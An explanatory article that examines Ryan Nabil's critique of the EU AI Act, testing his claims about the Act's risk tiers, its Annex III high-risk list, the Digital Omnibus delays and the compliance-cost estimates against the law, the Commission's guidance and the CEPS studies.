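# Ryan Nabil's critique of the EU AI Act and its risk-based framework

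## What does the EU AI Act require, and what has Ryan Nabil written about it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do, bans a few of them and sets detailed requirements for others. Ryan Nabil, a technology policy researcher, has argued against this design since the Act was a draft. He thinks its risk categories are too coarse and too rigid and its costs are a heavy burden on small firms. In his view, the United States should choose something closer to the British approach, in which existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors.

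Nabil was a research fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, DC, that favours free markets and light regulation, and a Fox Fellow at Sciences Po in Paris. Nabil later became director of technology policy and senior fellow at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (NTUF), the think tank of a US advocacy group for taxpayers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' profile *Ryan Nabil*. Nabil's work covers AI, data privacy, broadband and financial technology. Nabil still used the NTUF title in *Building a Coherent U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, a submission to the White House dated 27 October 2025, and seems to have published nothing on the Act since.

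### One law, four tiers

The Act is a horizontal regulation, which means that one law covers AI in every sector, from hiring to border control, instead of separate rules for each. It applies alongside the EU's older safety laws for products such as lifts and toys. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

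The European Commission's overview of the Act describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse as a result. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, must meet a long list of requirements before they can be sold. Limited-risk systems, which the Commission now files under "transparency risk", are subject to disclosure rules; a chatbot, for example, must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, are minimal risk, and the Act imposes no duties on them.

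Minimal risk is the largest group. While preparing the draft, the Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, a figure it repeats in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act. The estimate predates the spread of generative AI, so the share may well be different today.

Member states can help industry draw up codes of conduct for minimal-risk systems, the Act's bottom tier, but these codes are voluntary. Summaries of the Act often get this tier wrong. In *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, a March 2025 submission to the White House, Nabil (2025) incorrectly writes that minimal-risk systems "require AI developers to comply with a code of conduct".

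### What the provider of a high-risk system has to do

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. First, it can be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, as in robot-assisted surgery. Second, it is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, unless an exception applies. Annex III lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

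The CV-sorting tool comes under Annex III. Before the first sale, its maker must work out what harm the tool could do and reduce it, using data good enough to minimise discriminatory results. The tool must keep logs so that someone can later trace how it reached a result. The company must also write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the employers who will use the tool. It must make human oversight possible and ensure that the tool is accurate, robust and secure against attack. A conformity assessment then checks the tool against these requirements, and in many cases the provider does this assessment itself. Finally, the company registers the tool in an EU database.

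Duties like these are ex ante rules, which a company must meet before its product reaches the market, whereas liability law applies after someone has suffered harm. The Act also requires the provider to keep monitoring the tool after the sale and to report serious incidents, and a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment.

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from its four tiers. Their providers must meet transparency and copyright requirements, including publishing a summary of the training data. If a model is so capable or so widely used that it could pose systemic risks, its provider must also assess and reduce those risks.

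The EU and national governments share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems on their markets. The maximum fine for one of the banned practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) by Luiza Jarovsky, who writes a newsletter on AI law.

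### The Digital Omnibus and the present timetable

Most of the duties on the CV tool's maker do not apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Negotiators reached a deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament voted for it on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. The two institutions signed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

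Its main effect is to delay the high-risk rules, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026, according to a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (*Artificial Intelligence*). The postponement took effect six days before that date. The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. Nabil criticises the high-risk requirements more than any other part of the Act, but no company has yet had a legal duty to meet them, so claims about what they cost or how much innovation they prevent are still largely forecasts.

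The delay happened because the technical standards that show providers how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that are supposed to run the system. The European Parliament and Council concede in the opening recitals that this had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". Critics of the Act's costs can fairly quote that, but the lawmakers blame late preparation and keep the risk tiers.

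They did narrow the high-risk category slightly. According to the recitals, the old definition of "safety component" could cover more systems than the risks justified. The new definition excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation. The Omnibus also extends some of the relief for small firms, including simpler technical documentation, to companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. It replaces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning.

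Another change makes the law slightly less horizontal. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can instead write AI requirements under the machinery law. The Commission can also exempt some other products from parts of the Act where the sector's own law already gives equivalent protection.

Not all of the amendments loosen the rules. The Omnibus gives the AI Office more power over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and banking. It also adds the ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

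The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes in the Omnibus.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first eight bans and the AI literacy duty apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules apply; enforcement starts for the rules already in application |
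| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies; older generative systems must mark their output as AI-generated |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply |

### Nabil's texts, 2021 to 2025

Nabil first criticized the Act when it was a four-month-old draft. *The EU's Recently Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act Goes Too Far*, published in the American magazine The National Interest on 16 August 2021, warns US policymakers not to copy it. Nabil predicts that the draft will "hobble" startups and that Europe's most innovative companies may leave for London or Silicon Valley. He credits America's "hands-off approach" with more innovation than the EU's "top-down one".

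Even then, Nabil welcomed the draft's bans on social scoring and biometric surveillance, and its limits on police facial recognition, as "a step in the right direction". Nabil treated these as restraints on governments, while the article's objections concerned duties on businesses.

The final law still contains the restrictions that Nabil liked, although "biometric surveillance" only loosely describes what it bans. Police generally may not use AI to identify people remotely in real time in public places. Other remote biometric identification, such as finding a shoplifter in old footage, is generally legal but classified as high-risk. In March 2025 Nabil listed the banned practices without saying whether banning them was a good idea.

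By 2023 Nabil had moved to NTUF and was writing to governments directly. The *Consultation Response to the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 21 June, commented on the British government's white paper, which proposed to regulate AI through existing regulators. *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), a letter dated 7 July, answered a White House request for comments on how the United States should regulate AI. Nabil later described it as a warning that an overly restrictive federal framework would threaten American innovation.

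Nabil's next two texts were about regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. In October 2023 he presented the idea to foreign-affairs readers in Australian Outlook, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' publication. In 2024 he published a 54-page article in the Journal of Law, Economics & Policy on how to design sandboxes for AI.

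Both 2025 submissions went to the Trump administration. The March submission offered advice on the government's planned AI Action Plan and contains Nabil's fullest later discussion of the EU law. The October submission was a response to a request for ideas on regulatory reform. It does not name the Act, but it does say that an "overly prescriptive framework" would limit adaptability if it overlooked the differences between uses of AI.

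Nabil's tone changed a lot between 2021 and March 2025. He now calls the EU's approach "well-informed" and "detailed", and finds it understandable that the EU wanted one law. Both the member states and the Parliament must agree to every EU law of this kind, so passing one is easier than passing several.

Nabil now argues against copying the Act on the grounds that American law resembles English law, so the British model should suit it better. Nabil also thinks Congress often legislates on technology with less deliberation than the EU does, which would make it riskier to write a fixed list of high-risk uses into an American statute.

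Nabil's view of the United States also changed. In the 2021 article, he praised its hands-off approach. In the March 2025 submission, he criticised "binary thinking" among Republicans who might treat every AI rule as harmful, and warned that the lack of a coherent federal framework could lead to more misuse of AI and a patchwork of state laws.

Nabil's objections to the Act itself hardly changed. He still calls its definition of AI vague and too broad and still thinks it labels too many uses high-risk, citing the 2021 article in support. To describe the Act's contents, the March 2025 submission relies mostly on sources from the draft period: the Commission's 2021 proposal, a law firm's note from November 2021, and an April 2022 explainer by Lilian Edwards for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The submission cites the adopted regulation only for the rule on sandboxes.

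Some details are out of date as a result. Nabil's table of the tiers, from the 2022 explainer, puts emotion recognition under limited risk. The final law bans it in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and lists it as high-risk elsewhere.

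## Does a fixed list of high-risk uses match the risks?

In the March 2025 submission, Nabil writes that the EU's risk-based approach sounds reasonable at first but has two major problems. The first is that the tiers do not separate dangerous uses from harmless ones within the same sector, so a low-risk tool can face heavy regulation just because it is used in education, employment or law. The second is that nobody can predict which uses will be dangerous in ten years, so a list of high-risk uses written into a statute will go out of date.

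Nabil had already complained in 2021 that the draft's definition of AI covered ordinary statistics. The definition matters because the Act does not apply to software that is not AI, whatever its use.

### What counts as AI

The 2021 draft counted software as AI if it used a method from a list in its annex and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included machine learning, but also "statistical approaches" and "Bayesian estimation", as Nabil pointed out in The National Interest. Bayesian estimation is a standard way of updating an estimate as new data come in, and statisticians used it long before anyone called it AI. Nabil was right that, read literally, the draft covered a lot of ordinary software.

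The final law has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The system must have some autonomy and may, but need not, adapt after release. The Irish law firm Matheson, in *Is your AI System high risk* (2026), concludes that not every software application or automated decision-making tool falls under the Act. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude basic data processing, classical rule-of-thumb programs, simple predictions such as an average of past values, and some established methods of mathematical optimisation.

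The 2021 complaint is therefore mostly out of date, but a Bayesian spam filter that learns from examples would probably still count as AI. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also added a list of AI types, including expert systems and "search and optimisation", for accrediting the bodies that check high-risk systems. But the label alone places no burden on the maker of a spam filter, since spam filters are minimal risk. A broad definition becomes a burden only if the list of high-risk uses is also broad.

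Nabil repeated the complaint in 2025, but the critics he cites in support wrote between 2021 and June 2023, before EU negotiators agreed on the final text in December 2023. He dates one source, a position paper by the German AI Association, to March 2021, a month before the Commission published its draft.

The final definition of AI has a different weakness. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an app that recommends political parties to voters is high-risk if it is AI, because it can influence votes. If the app only uses fixed scoring to compare answers to a questionnaire, it is not AI and the Act does not apply. Yet the two apps could influence voters equally. Nabil argues that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying technology, and this example would have supported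 his argument better than Bayesian estimation.

### Critical infrastructure

Nabil's main example of the first problem is a nuclear power plant. He writes that using AI to optimise the plant's operations carries significant risk, while using it to find minor cosmetic flaws there carries much less. He claims the Act nevertheless puts every use of AI in running critical infrastructure into the high-risk tier.

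This claim is wrong. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, publishes a copy of the current list as *Annex III*. The relevant entry covers only AI "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that detects scratches is not a safety component. The 2021 draft had the same limit, so it was already wrong then. Nabil took the claim from the law firm's November 2021 note.

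When the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component in the Omnibus, they also excluded AI used solely for non-safety quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The dangerous part of Nabil's example does not fit the Act either. The European Commission's draft guidelines say that AI safety components in nuclear energy production fall outside the Annex III entry because treaties and other EU laws cover nuclear power. Only AI in a nuclear plant's electricity components could fall under the entry.

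The draft guidelines will not be binding even when final, but they are the most detailed account so far of which uses the Commission considers high-risk in each sector. All the examples below come from them.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to live traffic | Analysing traffic flow without controlling it |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid shutdowns | Forecasting energy demand |
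| Education | Grading tests that count towards a final mark | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| Credit | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company from its balance sheet |
| Elections | A chatbot that tries to win votes for a candidate | A neutral chatbot that explains where to vote |

Nabil also overstates how much of the economy the list covers. In The National Interest, he named whole sectors as potentially high-risk, including finance, health and IT, and said they produce 35% of the EU's GDP. But Annex III covers particular uses within a sector. In finance, for example, it lists credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but exempts fraud detection. Nabil's 2025 submission says that the Act could hamper innovation in legal services, but the entry on justice covers AI used by or for courts and in alternative dispute resolution, so a law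 firm's tool for reviewing contracts is not on the list.

Some of the boundaries between high-risk and other uses are still odd. According to the European Commission, infrastructure AI is high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive. The same traffic-light software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. The Commission also accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could disrupt the electricity supply, but it doesn't classify such forecasting as high-risk because the link to harm is not direct. In one passage it treats AI that detects worn parts as a safety component, but elsewhere it says predictive maintenance of gas pipelines is not high-risk because other safety systems keep working independently.

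So the tiers do not always match the risks in infrastructure. But their errors mostly seem to be leaving out risky systems, whereas Nabil objects that they include harmless ones.

### The language test

Nabil's other example is stronger. In The National Interest, he objected that the draft would regulate the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that many universities accept as proof of English. The draft covered AI that assesses "participants in tests commonly required for admission to educational institutions". In 2025, Nabil made the same point about online language exams, which are often cheaper than traditional tests such as TOEFL and IELTS.

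His explanation in 2025 was that the Act "considers the use of AI in education as high risk". That is too sweeping. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Annex III lists four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

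Tutoring is not on the list of high-risk uses. The draft guidelines exclude language-learning software that corrects students' mistakes but does not lead to a certificate, so Duolingo's ordinary app is not high-risk, though its test probably is.

Lawmakers dropped the wording about admission tests that Nabil quoted, so the test is only probably high-risk. It could still qualify as an evaluation of learning outcomes, which the European Commission understands to include issuing certificates. But when students choose to use a system themselves, the Commission would count it as high-risk only if it leads to a credential that "the relevant public authorities" recognise. It is unclear whether acceptance by universities is enough. The test might also fall under the entry on levels of education, which the Commission applies to skill assessments that determine whether someone is eligible for a course.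 If AI also watches the candidates for cheating, the entry on monitoring may apply.

Nabil adds that a language exam would have to meet the same compliance standards as medical diagnostics. The requirements are the same, but the checks differ. The exam's provider would carry out its own conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus that AI in a medical device is high-risk under the product rules only if the device already needs a third-party assessment.

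Whether the exam is low-risk depends on what counts as harm. Nobody gets physically hurt, but a wrong score can deprive an applicant of a university place, and a system that misjudges certain accents could do this to thousands of people. The Commission bases its case for including education on harms of this kind, namely discrimination and damage to people's careers and livelihoods. Nabil separately points out that a cheap online exam helps people who cannot afford or reach a traditional test centre. That benefit does not affect how the Act classifies an individual exam.

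### The exception for systems that pose no significant risk

The 2021 draft classified every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The final law added an exception in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Nabil's March 2025 submission does not mention this exception, which answers part of his first objection.

A provider can claim the exception if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples are again from the European Commission's draft guidelines:

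- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusually low grades. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
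- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents that come with an application.

In each of these cases, the system does not materially influence the decision. A university could use AI to file applications by subject, but the exception does not apply if the software ranks the applicants, even if the provider requires a person to approve the ranking.

The exception never applies to profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance, reliability or behaviour. The Commission expects that AI on the education list will often profile people. A language exam that scores each candidate almost certainly does, so the exception would not help Duolingo.

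Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register it in the EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in the Omnibus but kept both duties.

The exception only partly answers Nabil, because it depends on how much the AI influences a decision, not on how much the decision matters. The European Commission states that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions. Software that grades a short quiz is therefore high-risk if the quiz counts towards the final mark, just like software that grades the final exam. This part of Nabil's first objection still holds, though his nuclear plant example does not illustrate it.

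The Commission could fix this without a new law. Article 6 allows it to add conditions to the exception if there is reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It would do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

### Can the list keep up with the technology?

The best evidence for Nabil's second objection is the Act's own history. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It classified systems by their intended purpose, and the model behind a chatbot has no single purpose. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, lawmakers added rules for these models during the negotiations. Nabil is right that few people could have predicted the speed of this change five years earlier.

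Luckily, lawmakers were still negotiating the bill when chatbots spread. If chatbots had spread two years later, the EU would have had to amend a finished law, as it did to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The European Parliament and Council justify the new ban by "technological and societal developments" since they adopted the Act. The Commission cannot extend the list of banned practices by itself, so the EU needed a new regulation, and the ban began to apply 28 months after the Act entered into force.

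Annex III is easier to change. New technology also affects it less than Nabil suggests, because it lists uses rather than techniques. An employer who filters job applications with a new chatbot falls under the same entry as one who uses a ten-year-old statistical model. The European Commission already applies the list to AI agents, which can carry out chains of actions. If several linked agents together influence a listed decision, the Commission treats them as one system.

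General-purpose tools are harder to classify because the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a teacher could grade essays with it. Under the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. A school may be much less able to meet those duties than the company that built the chatbot.

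Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk, and it must review the list every year. Adding a ninth area would take a new law. AI companions, for example, do not obviously fit into any of the eight. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether new areas are needed.

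Even a delegated act seems likely to take about a year. The Commission has to draft the change and consult experts, and then the European Parliament and Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. That is much faster than the three years it took to pass the Act, but AI companies now release several generations of models in a year.

The Commission does not seem to have used these powers on Annex III yet. The Omnibus changed other annexes but not this one. There has also been little experience to learn from, because the rules for Annex III uses only start in December 2027.

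The Commission has been slow to produce the guidelines, though. They were due in February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May, as Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that there is no formal timetable for adopting the final version. Nabil is wrong to treat the list as fixed in law, but it could still be nearly fixed in practice if the Commission is equally slow to update it.

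### Critics on both sides

Like Nabil, Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, doubts that the tiers track risk. He argues that the Act is not truly risk-based because it relies on preset categories instead of assessing risks case by case, has little empirical evidence behind it, and does not properly weigh risks against benefits. Nabil's language exam example illustrates the last point well.

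Ebers, however, thinks the EU can fix much of this while implementing the Act, through guidelines, technical standards and delegated acts. The draft guidelines partly support his view, since they keep many harmless tools out of the high-risk category. But guidelines can only interpret the law, so to exempt the short quiz, the Commission would have to use its power to change the exception.

The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, by contrast, think the Act protects fundamental rights too weakly. Its method is based on product safety law, so it relies heavily on providers to assess their own systems and on standards bodies to work out the technical details. They doubt that this method suits rights such as non-discrimination, where the difficult questions are not technical.

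One of the European Commission's own examples suggests they have a point. The draft guidelines would exempt a tool that analyses a student's keystrokes and mouse movements during an online exam and reports that the behaviour is "consistent with cheating", as long as a human supervisor was already suspicious. This seems to be profiling, which should rule out the exemption. A false report could lead to a formal investigation of an innocent student, yet the tool's provider would not have to meet the accuracy and data requirements for high-risk systems.

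## What would compliance cost, and would it hold back startups?

Nabil objects to the high-risk label mainly because of its cost. In The National Interest, he wrote that a small firm with one high-risk product could face compliance costs of up to €400,000, which would reduce its profits by 40%. He also cited an estimate that the Act could cut AI investment in Europe by 20% and cost the economy €31 billion over five years.

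Nabil concluded from these figures, which are all for the 2021 draft, that many European businesses "might simply turn away from innovating in many sectors" and that the most innovative might leave for London or Silicon Valley.

Nabil attributes the €31 billion to "one estimate" and the €400,000 to "EU estimates". But all the main figures appear in the material that the Center for Data Innovation (CDI) published three weeks earlier with Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). The CDI is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry think tank in the United States. Mueller took his numbers from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Brussels think tank CEPS wrote that study with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone.

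### The €31 billion

CEPS and its partners started with an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated how long it would take to meet five requirements, on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They put the cost of staff and outside services at €29,277 per system per year, or 17% of the development cost.

They then estimated the number of AI systems in the EU by dividing forecasts of AI investment by €170,000. Under the higher of two forecasts, the costs for 2021 to 2025 total €31.3 billion. But that figure assumes that every AI system has to meet the requirements and that no company was already doing any of the work.

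The draft imposed these requirements only on high-risk systems, so the supporting study also calculated the costs assuming that 10% of systems were high-risk and that companies already did some of the work as part of normal business. Those costs add up to €2.4 billion over the five years, or about €4.4 billion with conformity assessments. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), the study team's reply to the CDI, says the CDI "grossly" exaggerated the cost by using the wrong rows. The reply came out in September, a month after Nabil's article, so he could not have known about it.

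Mueller defended his estimate to the technology news site Tech Monitor. He called the 10% assumption arbitrary and said that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed to the high-risk rules. A Commission official replied that not every AI application in a listed area would be high-risk.

The table scales the supporting study's five-year totals to different shares of high-risk systems. It uses the higher investment forecast and leaves out conformity assessments.

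| Share of systems that are high-risk | Full cost, 2021–2025 | Cost minus work companies already do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (bottom of the Commission's range) | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 10% (CEPS) | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 15% (top of the Commission's range) | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 35% (Mueller's share of the economy) | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |

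Even if Mueller were right about the 35%, the €31 billion would be almost three times too high. Nabil should not have used it.

Mueller had reason to question the 10% figure, though. In its impact assessment, the European Commission guessed that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk, and admitted it could not be precise until lawmakers settled the list. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also challenged the figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). He thought the draft defined high-risk too broadly for that figure to hold, and asked for a replacement assessment. The final law's high-risk category is narrower than the draft's, but AI has spread to many more products since 2021, so the true share is still uncertain.

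### The 20% and the 35%

Mueller's estimate of lost investment seems to be the same calculation. In the CDI's press release, Mueller put compliance costs at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. Tech Monitor reported the predicted fall in investment as "20%, or €10.9bn". But €10.9 billion is about 16% of the €66 billion that companies would invest in AI in the EU in 2025 under the higher forecast. So the CDI apparently counted all compliance spending, on all AI systems, as lost investment.

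A proper estimate would have to account for how companies respond to higher costs, since they might cancel projects, raise prices or accept lower profits. It would also have to include any benefits. The European Commission argued that clear rules would increase trust in AI and therefore demand for it, but did not put a number on this. Mueller told Tech Monitor there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European startups. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the CEPS study for calculating only compliance costs and leaving out effects such as consumer trust or a disproportionate burden on small firms.

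Nabil's claim that the affected sectors produce 35% of the EU's GDP overstates their share, and it also overlooks that the Act regulates uses rather than whole sectors. Mueller's report, as quoted by CEPS, valued the affected sectors at about €3.4 trillion, roughly a quarter of the EU's GDP of over €13 trillion at the time. The press release describes the share as more than a third of the economy's "non-financial sectors", which Nabil presented as a share of GDP.

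### The €400,000 and the 40%

This figure has a better basis. It comes from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, whom the CEPS team interviewed twice. Cobbaert described a company with 100 employees that puts one medical device on the market and has no quality management system, which is a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. The AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one.

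Cobbaert estimated one-off costs of €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year, so the first year would cost up to €401,450. The most expensive item was the quality management system, at up to €160,000. CEPS later objected that the CDI had probably added the one-off and annual costs together, but this was a little unfair, since the supporting study does the same.

Nabil applies the total to firms with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. He calls them small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), but these limits match the EU's definition of a "small" enterprise. The EU's SME category goes up to 249 employees and €50 million in turnover. Cobbaert's company had 100 employees, so it was too big for Nabil's definition.

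The 40% is simple arithmetic. A firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10% makes €1 million, and €400,000 is 40% of that. The result depends heavily on the size of the firm:

| Turnover | Profit at a 10% margin | €400,000 as share of profit | €71,400 (later years) as share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €200,000 | 200% | 36% |
| €10 million | €1 million | 40% | 7% |
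| €50 million | €5 million | 8% | 1.4% |

So the 40% applies only to a firm at the very top of Nabil's size range, and only in its first year. It also depends on the cost being the same for firms of every size. CEPS and its partners assumed instead that about half of the set-up costs would rise with the number of employees. They estimated that a 50-person firm would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year if it had no quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had one. For a firm with a profit of €1 million, that is at most 32% of profit without a system and 20% with one.

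Even these figures are probably too high for most of the uses in Annex III. They include fees for an outside body to audit the company and review its product, as the law on medical devices requires. Under both the draft and the final AI Act, the maker of a CV-sorting tool can do the conformity assessment itself. Without the outside checks, the upper estimate for the 50-person firm falls to about €230,000, or 23% of its profit.

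On the other hand, the study values a company's own labour at only €32 an hour. Most experts at a workshop on the estimates thought this was too low for AI specialists. The study also leaves out most legal advice and the revenue a company loses if compliance delays its launch.

The smallest firms would have the most trouble. By the study's formula, a ten-person company without a quality management system would pay up to about €252,000 in the first year, or €185,000 without the outside checks. If its turnover were €2 million, either amount would take most or all of its profit. Many startups have no profit and would have to pay with their investors' money. Nabil's 40% is a poor estimate for a typical small firm, but he is right that the burden could be very heavy.

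### Why the Commission's estimate is so much lower

In its impact assessment, the European Commission expected a high-risk system to cost its provider only €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body had to check it. It started from the same €29,277 as Mueller, but removed the cost of accuracy and robustness because a company needs a working product anyway. It also removed the cost of human oversight, which it assigned to the organisation using the system. That left about €10,000, which the Commission cut by about a third because it assumed companies would already be doing that share of the work.

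The cost estimate did not include setting up a quality management system. Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That assumption seems reasonable for a medical device manufacturer, but much less so for a new company selling recruitment software. CEPS conceded that these setup costs were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs".

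Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, point out that the impact assessment and the supporting study are separate sources that count different costs, which the CDI missed. The two also differ on the effect on startups. The impact assessment concludes that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", but the supporting study warns that the upfront cost of quality management may be too high for SMEs and could create one. Nabil could have made a stronger argument from that warning than from the €31 billion figure.

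### Relief for small firms

The final law does more for small firms than the 2021 draft did. SMEs can submit simplified technical documentation, and firms with fewer than ten employees can also meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simpler way. SMEs get priority access to regulatory sandboxes. Conformity assessment fees must take a firm's size into account, though this does not help a provider that assesses its own product.

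The law also limits fines for small firms. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000.

None of this exempts a small firm from the main work of testing its product, checking its data and managing its risks. The relief probably lowers the costs in Cobbaert's example, but nobody seems to have recalculated them for the final law.

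The Commission proposed a limit of 750 employees and €150 million in turnover for the slightly larger companies that share in this relief under the Digital Omnibus, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. It expected the simpler documentation to save companies at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers the whole package, including changes to data and cybersecurity laws.

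The €225 million is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2021 estimate that the high-risk requirements would cost all companies together between €100 million and €500 million in 2025, before conformity assessments. If simpler paperwork for some companies can save €225 million a year, that estimate was probably too low, though part of the difference may come from growth in the AI market. DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group for technology companies, puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, as cited in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, but that figure must also be largely a forecast.

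### Are startups avoiding high-risk AI or leaving Europe?

Nabil predicts that some firms will avoid high-risk products and others will leave Europe. The first seems more likely. Even the European Commission thought AI companies might shift investment to uses the Act does not cover. Some of the CEPS team's interviewees also said they might stay out of regulated AI to avoid the costs.

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, offers more recent evidence. In September and October 2025, the researchers conducted 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations and held a workshop with 15 participants. Themes in the answers included avoiding AI or high-risk products, slower development, sceptical investors and a disproportionate burden on SMEs.

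Most participants nevertheless supported the Act's aims, and another theme was that compliance could be a competitive advantage. With such a small sample, the study can show what kinds of problems companies expect but not how common they are. The researchers chose participants for their variety, not at random, and the German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study and gave them access to its networks. The interviews took place before the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules.

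The evidence that startups will leave is weaker. Mueller also mentioned a brain drain, but ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists it among the "unquantifiable costs" that his estimate excludes, so none of the figures Nabil cites measures relocation.

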